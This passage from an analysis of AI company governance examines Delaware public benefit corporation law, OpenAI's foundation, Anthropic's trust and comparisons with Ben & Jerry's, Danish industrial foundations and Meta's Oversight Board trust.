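| DeepMind's ethics agreement | Probably nobody independent of Google | Google, as DeepMind's owner |
| Google's weapons pledge (ended 2025) | Nobody in court; employees by protest | Google |
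| xAI's benefit status (ended 2024) | Stockholders | Usually two-thirds of the votes in each class of shares |

Only OpenAI's rows include a public official, because OpenAI began as a charity. Nobody has a right to sue on the public's behalf over Anthropic's, Google's or xAI's promises.

### Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both Delaware public benefit corporations. The statute, Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, requires directors to balance stockholders' profits, the interests of people affected and the stated public benefit, but it assigns no weights to them. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a Harvard Law School paper on OpenAI and Anthropic, point out that directors could give profit a weight of a third or a fifth; by the same reasoning, they could give it nine-tenths.

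Directors meet the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose they release a model after reading a report that puts the chance of a serious accident at 2%, because a delay would lose the company a large customer. To win, a plaintiff would have to prove that the directors were uninformed, that they had a personal conflict of interest, or that no sensible person would have released the model. The last would be almost impossible to prove if competitors had released models with similar risks. The same test protects directors who delay the model and lose the customer.

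Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would create one at an ordinary company. Dario Amodei could therefore count as disinterested when voting on a release that would raise the value of his Anthropic shares.

Even directors who fail the test will rarely owe damages. Delaware companies can include a clause in their certificate that frees directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Fried and Reiter report that OpenAI Group's certificate contains such a clause. Under the PBC statute, failing to balance the three interests does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for the purposes of this clause if the director has no conflict of interest, unless the certificate provides otherwise. A court could still order the directors to stop what they were doing, but stockholders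 who cannot win damages have less reason to pay for a lawsuit.

Only stockholders who hold at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million of stock if the company is listed, can sue over the balancing duty. Anthropic's listing lowered the required holding from about $19 billion of stock, at its May 2026 valuation, to $2 million, or about 24,000 shares at the listing price.

Members of the public cannot sue over the balancing duty because, under the statute, directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Someone harmed by an AI model might sue the company for the injury, but not for its directors' failure to balance competing interests. Enforcement is therefore left to investors, who would often lose money if they won a case for more caution. According to Fried and Reiter, Delaware's courts have given no guidance on how directors should strike the balance.

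A PBC must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on its progress towards the public benefit. The board chooses the standards for measuring that progress, and the company need not publish the report unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

Until 2020, Delaware required a two-thirds vote for a PBC to give up its status. A majority of the votes is now enough once the board has proposed the change. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% would supply that majority, unless the certificate requires more. Under the old rule, they would also have needed about a third of the Class A votes. In both Anthropic and OpenAI, the special shares protect the mission better than the statute does. The directors elected by Anthropic's trust could still refuse to propose the change, and any change to OpenAI's stated public benefit needs the Foundation's approval.

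### Charities and purpose trusts

An attorney general who supervises a charity does not need to own shares or prove a personal loss to intervene. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said his office's terms for OpenAI "ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose" (Claims Journal, 2026). According to Fried and Reiter, the states could apparently intervene if the Foundation appointed company directors who acted against the mission, or failed to remove them. The states could also act, in principle, if the Foundation's safety committee neglected its work.

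However, an attorney general is usually an elected politician with many other cases and may see the public interest differently from the charity. The trust that controls the Hershey chocolate company exists to fund a school for children in need. In 2002 its trustees planned to sell the company to diversify the school's investments. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, objected that a sale would hurt the local community and obtained an injunction, and the trustees gave up. He had acted mainly for the town rather than the school. The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that stopping the sale cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion.

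OpenAI's beneficiary is all of humanity, whose interests are much harder to identify than a school's. An official who wanted to put California's economy first could probably argue that humanity would benefit too.

No attorney general oversees a purpose trust that is not charitable. Delaware law lets the trust document name who can enforce it, and in Anthropic's case these are the company and certain long-standing stockholders. They would have a strong reason to sue trustees who obstructed a profitable product, but less reason to sue trustees who did nothing while Anthropic took reckless risks, since the company would be taking those risks and the stockholders might profit from them. Anthropic could reduce this bias by also giving a university or a safety charity the right to enforce the trust.

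### How a published charter becomes binding

American courts generally enforce a promise if the other side gave something in return, and sometimes if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. The public gave OpenAI nothing in return for its Charter. A rival laboratory might argue that it relied on the Charter's promise of assistance when making plans, but OpenAI left the terms to later agreements, so a court would have little to enforce. Donors have a somewhat better argument because they gave money, but Musk, who was a donor, lost his case because he sued too late.

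A charter can become binding if a company writes it into a contract. OpenAI did this in the operating agreement of its earlier for-profit company. But normally only the parties can enforce a contract, and they can agree to change it, as OpenAI and Microsoft did with their AGI clause.

A promise in the company's certificate of incorporation binds future directors and anyone who later buys shares. OpenAI Group's mission-only rule is in its certificate, which also protects directors from any liability for following the rule or "facilitating compliance" with it. That protection, which an ordinary policy document would not provide, gives a nervous director a strong legal reason to choose caution on safety.

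Regulators can also include a company's promise in the conditions they set for it. The attorneys general set conditions for not objecting to OpenAI's recapitalisation, and they may intervene if OpenAI breaks them. Promises left out of such conditions do not become binding this way, and California's conditions did not require OpenAI to keep its Charter's promise to stop competing.

A promise that is none of these things can still expose a company to lawsuits if it is misleading. Anthropic's investors could sue if they lost money because the company had made materially false statements about its safety practices. Any damages would go to investors, not the public, and the risk of a suit would give Anthropic a reason to describe its commitments more cautiously.

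### Whether structure can resist profit

Soon after OpenAI's board crisis, Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita argued in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) that AI companies need so much cash that even creative corporate structures will struggle to restrain the profit motive. He also warned, according to the magazine Board Agenda, that if AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a safety-minded board to "pull the plug". He concluded that corporate innovations "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks", though they could help until governments acted.

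*Aligned Restructuring of AI Startups*, by the legal scholar Gad Weiss (2026), examines OpenAI's profit cap and Anthropic's trust as attempts to align a company with the public interest. Fried and Reiter cite an earlier version of his work for three ways investors and others can apply this pressure. Venture capitalists who pay in stages can withhold the next payment, large technology partners can use a start-up's dependence on them, and an indispensable founder can resist a focus on safety. OpenAI has experienced all three. Special shares do not prevent these pressures because none of them requires a vote.

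*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes the stronger claim that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all "move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension in favour of financial interest. The companies have very different structures, so their conduct should also differ if structure determined it. Lévesque attributes the similarity to their need for capital. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

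Capital needs explain much of what happened to OpenAI, but they don't determine how every developer behaves. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and lost business, while Google and OpenAI accepted similar terms. A post on LexBlog, a legal commentary site, attributes the difference to "leadership conviction, not corporate form", noting that OpenAI had the more elaborate structure. On this view, corporate structure can expose a governance failure but cannot prevent it.

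One disagreement with the Pentagon is not enough to show how much Anthropic's conduct depended on its leader's character and how much on its structure. A chief executive who turns away a powerful customer may need protection from investors. Anthropic's trust could have provided some, though the trustees do not appear to have taken a public part in the dispute. The next chief executive may have less conviction, and the structure would then matter more because the trustees could help choose that person.

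Fried and Reiter agree that people appointed to guard a company's mission may do too little, but argue that they may also do too much, because nobody can replace them and they have no financial incentive to pursue the mission well. They know of only three companies that combined profit-seeking investors with self-appointed guardians whose mission clashed sharply with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

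Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to let independent directors, who would choose their own successors, protect its social mission and "brand integrity". Unilever kept control of finance and operations. For two decades the two sides settled disputes privately. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The decision harmed investors. Several US states sold Unilever securities, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

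Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. The directors endangered the investors' money, Altman returned, and researchers reportedly among the most concerned about safety later left to start competing companies. But it is unclear whether OpenAI became less safe as a result, and they acknowledge that the directors may have fired Altman for other reasons. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the disputes the paper covers.

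Ben & Jerry's is a weak comparison for Anthropic's trust. Its independent directors had the right to object but did not control the money, and Unilever owned the whole company. They were closer to the ethics board that DeepMind wanted Google to respect. Anthropic's trustees choose most of the directors who run the company, so managers cannot bypass the trustees as easily. The case is better evidence that a board's legal rights are of limited use when the other side controls operations. The directors and Unilever fought three legal proceedings, and one was still under way in May 2026.

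Fried and Reiter regarded the stockholders' power to overrule Anthropic's trust as a sensible "kill switch" for investors. If Mowshowitz is right about the terms at listing, the founders and employees now hold that power. Outside investors could then be as exposed to overzealous trustees as OpenAI's investors are to the Foundation, while the trustees would still have to avoid alienating the company's insiders.

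The paper also gives a reason why good guardians at a single company may achieve little. If that company gives up a dangerous but profitable project, a competitor without guardians may take it over. This supports Tallarita's case for regulation, which would apply to every company.

The designers of Anthropic's trust claimed less for it than many critics suggest. Morley and colleagues called it a "modest experiment" and wrote that AI developers did not yet face the kind of laws and norms that constrain other powerful technologies. This is close to Tallarita's view that corporate governance can help during a transition. Morley and colleagues also reported the founders' belief that safety and commercial success "go hand in hand", which is a weaker defence of the trust. If the two always went together, ordinary directors would protect safety for the sake of profit, and Anthropic would not need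 the trust.

### Companies that foundations own

Foundations have controlled large businesses for generations, particularly in Denmark, where they control companies such as the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. A Danish industrial foundation has no owners. Its board follows the founder's charter, usually by keeping control of the company and giving some of the profits to research or charity.

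*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, a 2018 article by Steen Thomsen and colleagues, compared Danish companies with different kinds of owners. Those owned by foundations changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than the others. In 2004, Thomsen and Caspar Rose had found that foundation-owned companies listed on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed no worse than other listed companies. These studies are good evidence that a company can prosper under a board that investors cannot remove. The 2018 comparison probably exaggerates the effect on survival, because founders are more likely to leave a foundation a company that is already successful.

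The studies offer much less evidence on whether such a board would give up profit for safety. Fried and Reiter argue that Danish foundations such as Novo Nordisk's need money for their beneficiaries, so they want profit as other investors do. Bosch and Patagonia also have mission-minded owners, but no outside investors who would object to lower profits. The OpenAI Foundation's mission, by contrast, may require the company to abandon a lucrative model. But the Foundation also pays for its grants with wealth that is mostly OpenAI stock, so it resembles the Danish foundations more closely than Fried and Reiter acknowledge. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable financial interest.

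Anthropic's share classes show that control of a company can stay stable even when it raises very large sums. The Danish companies' low debt is harder to reproduce. Rijo reports that $42 billion of notes from the chip company Broadcom cover Anthropic's chip rent, at 9% interest that compounds instead of being paid in cash. At that rate the debt would double in about eight years. Danish foundations can be patient partly because they owe little, but an AI company's directors have to consider how they would pay for a long delay.

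### Meta's Oversight Board trust

Facebook, now Meta, used the same Delaware purpose trust law in 2019 to create a trust that supports its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Facebook initially gave the trust $130 million. Under the trust agreement of the Oversight Board (2019), as amended to December 2025, Meta cannot revoke the trust or take the money back, although it may swap assets for others of equal value. The trustees can amend the agreement if they think this necessary or advisable for its purpose, but only with Meta's consent. Changing the board's charter also requires the agreement of a majority of the board's members.

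Meta cannot rewrite the rules by itself, and the agreement has no equivalent of the power to overrule Anthropic's trustees. Meta's leverage is over future funding, which it has no general duty to provide. In the agreement, Meta states that it intends to follow the board's decisions on individual posts, but the board's opinions on wider policy are only advisory.

This arrangement is a useful precedent for giving overseers their own budget. Anthropic's trustees currently have to ask the company for resources. A trust with $130 million could hire its own technical staff and lawyers, at trivial cost to Anthropic.

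The precedent is much less informative about costly decisions. Restoring a deleted post costs Meta almost nothing. If a delay cost Anthropic only a tenth of its revenue for the third quarter of 2026, the company would lose $1.7 billion, thirteen times what Facebook first gave the trust. An endowment could pay for advice on whether to accept such a loss, but it could not replace the hundreds of billions of dollars that a leading AI developer needs from investors, lenders and customers.
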